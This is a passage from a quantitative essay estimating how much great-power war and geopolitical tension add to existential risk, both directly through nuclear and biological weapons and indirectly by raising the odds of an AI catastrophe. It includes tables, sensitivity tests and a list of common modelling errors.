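Past wars are a poor guide to this risk, as two estimates from much the same historical records show. Clare once put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%, assuming that battle deaths follow a power law all the way up to the whole of humanity. Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest years since 1816. The median of the hundred best fits gave a yearly chance of extinction from war of about 6 in 100 trillion, roughly two billion times lower than the yearly equivalent of Clare's estimate. When Grilo used a power law, his result almost matched Clare's, and when he took the mean of the same hundred fits, it rose to 0.13% a year, about ten times higher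 than Clare's. Clare has since accepted that his figure was too high, but thinks Grilo's is far too low for a world with nuclear weapons and advancing biotechnology. Grilo, whose estimate for nuclear extinction is also the lowest that 80,000 Hours lists, offers his figure as a starting point that evidence about weapons could change. Neither figure should set the range, because the results depend so much on the choice of curve and average.

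Estimates for particular weapons are a better basis, though they too rely heavily on judgment. Most cover a century, so they have to be divided by the chance of a great-power war in that time to give the risk if such a war occurs. The last column below uses chances from one in three (the Founders Pledge figure) to 78% (implied by a rate of 1.5% a year).

| Estimate | Risk through great-power war over a century | Added risk if such a war happens |
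|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 80,000 Hours | 0.005% | 0.006–0.015% |
| Nuclear, Ord, if half comes from great-power war | 0.05% | 0.06–0.15% |
| Biological, 80,000 Hours | 0.005%, possibly more | 0.006–0.015%, possibly more |
| Biological, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, if all of it comes from great-power war | 0.019% | 0.02–0.06% |
| Biological, Ord, if war accounts for 12% | 0.4% | 0.5–1.2% |

The lowest nuclear and biological figures sum to about 0.01%, and the highest to about 1.4%. The 1.4% depends almost entirely on Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics and on the assumption that war accounts for as large a share of that risk as of his other large risks.

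Given a great-power war, a defensible range for the probability of existential catastrophe through nuclear or biological weapons is 0.01% to 1%, with 0.1% as a middle value. The 1% used in earlier examples is at the top of this range and suits readers who share Ord's concern about engineered pandemics, or who expect AI to help attackers much more than defenders. An estimate near 0.01% suits readers who think civilisation would almost always recover and who doubt that any pathogen could reach everyone.

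The range is much higher for disasters that humanity would survive. 80,000 Hours gives a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity. If half of that chance comes from great-power conflict, between 6% and 15% of great-power wars would kill that many people. At the middle value of 0.1%, a great-power war is 60 to 150 times as likely to kill at least 800 million people as to end humanity's potential through these weapons.

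## Combining the parts and testing the result

An estimate of war's contribution needs six inputs: AI risk, the AI timeline, the yearly chance of war, how much a war changes AI risk, how long that effect lasts, and the chance that a war ends humanity's potential without AI's involvement. The calculation below varies AI risk and the timeline while keeping the other four fixed.

The calculation uses an AI risk of either 20% (Ord's figure) or 1% (close to the sceptics' figures), and a median wait for advanced AI of either 5 or 50 years. The chance of a great-power war is 1.5% a year for the 74 years from the end of 2026 to 2100. A war that begins in the five years before advanced AI arrives doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe, and earlier wars don't affect those odds. If at least one war comes before advanced AI, there is a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear, biological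 or conventional destruction. Wars after advanced AI arrives do not count.

All of these are illustrations. The 0.5% is five times the middle value of 0.1% that the nuclear and biological evidence supports, though it is within the range of 0.01% to 1%. It is fairly close to 0.37%, the average of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

### The four cases

With a median of 5 years, advanced AI has a yearly arrival rate of 13.9%. The formula for a war in the last few years before AI then gives

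$$\frac{0.015}{0.015+0.139}\left(1-e^{-(0.015+0.139)\times 5}\right) \approx 5.2\%.$$

If the median time to advanced AI is 50 years, the arrival rate is 1.39% a year and the same formula gives 7.0%. But this median also implies a 36% chance that advanced AI arrives after 2100, and excluding those futures lowers the result to 4.4%.

Doubling the odds raises an AI risk of 20% to 33.3%, an increase of 13.3 percentage points, and an AI risk of 1% to 1.98%, an increase of 0.98 points. Multiplying these increases by the chance of a war in the last five years gives the AI channel's contribution. For the non-AI channel, the chance of a war at any time before advanced AI and before 2100 is 9.8% with the short timeline and 45.8% with the long one. Multiplying these chances by 0.5% gives the non-AI channel's contribution.

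| | AI risk 20%, median 5 years | AI risk 20%, median 50 years | AI risk 1%, median 5 years | AI risk 1%, median 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a war in the last five years before AI | 5.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| AI risk that such a war adds (points) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AI channel (points) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Chance of any war before AI | 9.8% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 45.8% |
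| Non-AI channel (points) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| War's contribution (points) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| AI channel's share | 93% | 72% | 51% | 16% |

The totals and shares come from unrounded figures, so the parts don't always add up exactly.

The assumed level of AI risk has the largest effect on the total. Raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies war's contribution by more than seven if the median AI timeline is 5 years, and by three if it is 50 years. Lengthening the median timeline from 5 to 50 years mainly changes each channel's share of the total. The AI channel's share falls from 93% to 72% if AI risk is 20%, and from 51% to 16% if it is 1%.

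At 20% AI risk, a distant AI arrival slightly raises the total. The AI channel shrinks only a little because two effects nearly cancel. With a 50-year median, AI may not arrive before 2100. With a 5-year median, AI often arrives within two or three years, which leaves less than the full five years for a war to start. The non-AI channel more than quadruples because a war has much longer to happen before AI arrives.

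The four cases are not equally likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel attributes about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow. That suggests giving more weight to the two cases that pair high risk with a short timeline and low risk with a long one. With 40% on each of those and 10% on each of the others, the average contribution is 0.50 points. With equal weights it is 0.48, so the correlation between risk and timeline hardly changes the average here.

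### Adding tension

Suppose there is a 60% chance of high tension between the great powers while people are building advanced AI, and that high tension raises the odds of an AI catastrophe by 30%. An AI risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, so tension raises them to 0.325, which is a probability of 24.5%. The expected addition is

$$60\% \times (24.5\% - 20\%) \approx 2.7 \text{ points.}$$

That is more than three times war's total contribution in the same case. Tension adds less if AI may not arrive this century, but it still adds more than war in three of the four cases.

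| | AI risk 20%, median 5 years | AI risk 20%, median 50 years | AI risk 1%, median 5 years | AI risk 1%, median 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war (points) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Tension (points) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Both (points) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

With the same beliefs about the world, someone who expects dangerous AI soon could therefore report that "great-power conflict" adds 0.75 points if the term means war alone, or 3.5 points if it includes tension. With Ord's AI figures, the same method gives 0.8 points for war alone and 2.1 with tension. His figure of 1.7 falls between them, but that is weak evidence for either number, since the other inputs are invented.

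If the 20% already averages over tense and calm futures, it includes the 2.5 percentage points that tension contributes, and adding them would count them twice. The same correction applies to war, but it matters more for tension because high tension is much more likely than war in any given five-year period.

#### Is 30% reasonable?

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It asked forecasters how much certain events, including an AI arms race by 2030, would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An arms race would count if the United States and China both spent heavily on AI, collaborated little on research and had roughly equal economies, or if private investment was very high and no single company was dominant. On average, an arms race would leave superforecasters' estimates unchanged and make experts'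 estimates 1.1 times as high.

Those ratios compare a race with the forecaster's existing estimate, which already includes the chance of a race. The superforecasters put that chance at 39%. If the experts did too, their ratio of 1.1 would mean that a race raises the odds of extinction by about 20% compared with no race. In the case of dangerous AI soon, tension would then add 1.8 points, still more than twice what war adds. Tension would only have to raise the odds by 8% to add as much as war.

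Only eight superforecasters and four experts answered that question, and a commercial race would count even without any hostility between states. They also said what they would conclude from learning of a race, which is different from how much danger the race would cause. Still, their answers are a reason to treat 30% as fairly high.

McCaslin and colleagues also report much larger ratios, 1.3 for superforecasters and 4.2 for experts, for a future with high AI spending, little political attention to safety, and expert agreement that AI is very hard to align with the goals its developers intend. Using 4.2 as the effect of tension would be a mistake, because learning that alignment is very hard raises the estimated risk from AI whether or not governments are hostile to each other.

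#### Tension also causes war

In the poppinfresh model, Clare considered measuring tension by the number of UN Security Council vetoes or by military spending as a share of the world economy, but instead used his own estimate of the chance that war breaks out. With that measure, anything that reduces tension reduces the chance of war by definition.

The contributions of war and high tension could overlap substantially. Suppose war is three times as likely under high tension as it is otherwise, and the average rate is still 1.5% a year. The rate is then about 2% when tension is high and 0.7% when it is low. Without any high tension, war's contribution in the case of dangerous AI soon would fall from 0.75 to 0.35 points, so 0.4 points depend on both war and high tension. Ending the high tension would remove about 3.1 points in total, while preventing only war would remove 0.75.

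### Sensitivity tests

The table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives war's contribution in percentage points, without tension, followed by the AI channel's share.

| Change | AI risk 20%, median 5 years | AI risk 20%, median 50 years | AI risk 1%, median 5 years | AI risk 1%, median 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 (93%) | 0.81 (72%) | 0.10 (51%) | 0.27 (16%) |
| War raises the odds of AI catastrophe by only 20% | 0.21 (77%) | 0.36 (37%) | 0.06 (17%) | 0.24 (4%) |
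| War halves the odds | −0.42 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| War affects AI for only one year | 0.23 (79%) | 0.36 (35%) | 0.06 (22%) | 0.24 (4%) |
| War affects AI however long ago it began | 1.35 (96%) | 3.14 (93%) | 0.14 (66%) | 0.44 (48%) |
| Non-AI chance is 0.1% | 0.71 (99%) | 0.63 (93%) | 0.06 (84%) | 0.09 (48%) |
| Non-AI chance is 5% | 1.19 (59%) | 2.88 (20%) | 0.54 (10%) | 2.33 (2%) |
| Wars after AI arrives also count | 1.15 (61%) | 1.10 (53%) | 0.60 (9%) | 0.60 (7%) |

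A war that delays AI enough to halve the odds of an AI catastrophe lowers total existential risk, but only if AI risk is high to begin with. If AI risk is 1%, halving it removes less risk than nuclear and biological weapons add. The dispute over whether war raises or lowers AI risk therefore matters most to readers who think that risk is high, and readers who put it at 1% can mostly ignore it.

Wars long before advanced AI could also reduce the risk. With a 50-year median, such wars are about four times as likely as wars in the last five years before advanced AI. If each lowered the odds of an AI catastrophe by 20%, they would cancel almost the entire AI channel. With a 5-year median, the same assumption would reduce the channel only from 0.70 to 0.55 points.

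How long a war's influence lasts matters most when AI is dangerous but distant. In that case, war's contribution ranges from 0.36 points if the influence lasts a year to 3.14 points if it never fades. The AI channel is larger under a short timeline if the influence lasts one or five years, nearly equal under both timelines if it lasts ten, and larger under a long timeline if it never fades.

The row with a 5% non-AI chance is a stress test, because 5% is ten times the starting value and well above anything the evidence supports. Even in that row, the AI channel supplies most of the total if AI is dangerous and near. The row for 0.1%, the middle value, is more realistic. In that row, the AI channel supplies nearly half of the total even when AI risk is 1% and AI is distant. The claim that war adds to existential risk mainly through nuclear and biological weapons when AI is safe or distant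 therefore holds only if the non-AI chance is higher than 0.1% or AI risk is well below 1%.

In the last row, every war until 2100 has the same 0.5% chance of a non-AI catastrophe, including wars after advanced AI arrives and second wars before it. The timeline then hardly affects the total and affects the shares much less. In the original table, AI's share looks much higher on short timelines partly because the calculation stops counting non-AI risk when AI arrives.

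The war rate is easier to test because war's contribution is almost proportional to it. 80,000 Hours lists two Metaculus forecasts from March 2023. One gives a 20% chance of a world war with over 10 million deaths before 2050, or about 0.8% a year. The other puts the median date for a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders at 2048, or about 2.8% a year. If dangerous AI arrives soon, war contributes 0.41 percentage points to existential risk at the first rate and 1.35 at the second. Most of the difference comes from what counts as a war, since the second forecast requires only a few hundred casualties and some occupied territory.

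### Averages instead of medians

Most people are unsure about several inputs. If they calculate once using a middle value for each, the result depends on which kind of middle value they choose.

Suppose someone thinks AI risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, and that the median wait is equally likely to be 5 or 50 years. Calculating the four cases separately and averaging them gives an expected reduction in existential risk of 0.48 points. A single calculation using the median of their combined timeline, 13 years, gives 0.64 points with the simple average of the two risks (10.5%), which is too high, and 0.36 points with their geometric mean (4.5%), which is too low.

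The same problem arises when combining different people's forecasts. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) reports four members' probabilities for a third world war: 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. It combines them with a geometric mean, which gives 15%, while the median is 11% and the simple average is 18%. Someone who thinks each of the four forecasts is equally likely to be right should use the simple average, which gives an estimate of war's contribution about 60% higher than the median does.

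A simple average has the opposite weakness, because one person's answer can dominate it. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study put AI extinction risk at 0.25% on average in the main survey, but at 0.94% in a later one. Of the seven who took part in the later survey, five hadn't changed their minds, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and one had gone from 1% to 4.2%. Reporting how much the result changes without the highest answer is worthwhile, even if there is no good reason to discard that answer.

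Inputs can also be correlated. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risk and nuclear weapons use. In this model, that correlation doesn't change the average total, because the two channels are added together, but it can reverse the pattern in the shares. With a 50-year median, a pessimist with an AI risk of 20% and a non-AI chance of 1% gets a contribution of 1.04 points, with 56% from AI. An optimist with an AI risk of 1% and a non-AI chance of 0.01% gets 0.05 points, with 90% from AI. The optimist thinks AI is much safer but attributes a larger share of war's contribution to it, because they think civilisation would survive almost any other kind of destruction.

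### What the model leaves out

The model treats all wars alike, so a week of fighting at sea doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe just as a world war does. It also treats every year alike, although tension, arsenals and AI progress change over time.

It also assumes that war never changes the arrival date of advanced AI and that the approach of advanced AI never makes war more likely. Academics who saw the poppinfresh model made a similar complaint, pointing out that new military technology could raise or lower tension between countries. They also said the model left out rogue states that might build weapons of mass destruction and regional conflicts that might draw in great powers, as conflict in the Balkans did before World War I. Omitting regional conflicts matters less here, because the war rate can include great-power wars that begin as regional ones.

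Adding these details wouldn't settle the most important disagreements, because a more detailed model would still need guesses for AI risk and for how much a war changes it. But the model can show how much each disagreement affects the estimate, which helps readers decide what to investigate first.

### Common errors

Several mistakes change the result in recognisable ways. The figures below are for an AI risk of 20% and a 5-year median unless the row gives another case.

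| Error | Effect on the result | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the extra AI risk if war happens as war's contribution | AI channel of 13.3 points instead of 0.70 | The figure stays the same when the chance of war changes |
| Treating every war by 2100 as one that can affect how people build AI | AI channel of 8.9 points instead of 0.70 | A shorter timeline leaves the AI channel unchanged |
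| Doubling the probability instead of the odds | AI channel of 1.05 points instead of 0.70 | The risk passes 100% once AI risk exceeds 50% |
| Using a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 as AI risk, then multiplying by the chance of arrival again | With a 50-year median, an AI channel of 0.44 points instead of 0.59 | The model implies a lower risk for the century than the forecast did |
| Counting tension as war | Total of 3.5 points instead of 0.75 | The total stays above zero when the chance of war is zero |

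Setting inputs to zero is a quick way to find most of these. If the chance of war is zero, war's contribution should also be zero. If AI risk is zero, only the non-AI channel should remain. McGuire's sum for Taiwan would fail the first test, because its AI and biology terms would stay at 0.64 points.

An AI risk figure can cover too much, and setting inputs to zero won't reveal this error. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from 2023, estimates an existential risk of 11.7% from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 points, and the other 6.0 come from catastrophes such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. With a 5-year median, an AI risk of 11.7% gives an AI channel of 0.48 points, and 5.7% gives 0.27. Someone who uses the larger figure and then adds a full non-AI channel counts some of the same nuclear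 wars and pandemics twice. The essay cautions that using single values instead of probability distributions could change its conclusions.

Stating the result as a percentage of total risk can also mix inputs. McGuire and Ottinger say their 1.5 points are 8% of all catastrophic risk by the experts' figures and 17% by the superforecasters' figures, but the 1.5 points come from an average of the two groups' AI and biology forecasts. Recalculating the points with each group's own forecasts gives 9% and 14%. The invasion still accounts for a larger share of risk by the superforecasters' figures, mainly because they see less danger from everything else, but the gap between the groups shrinks by almost half.
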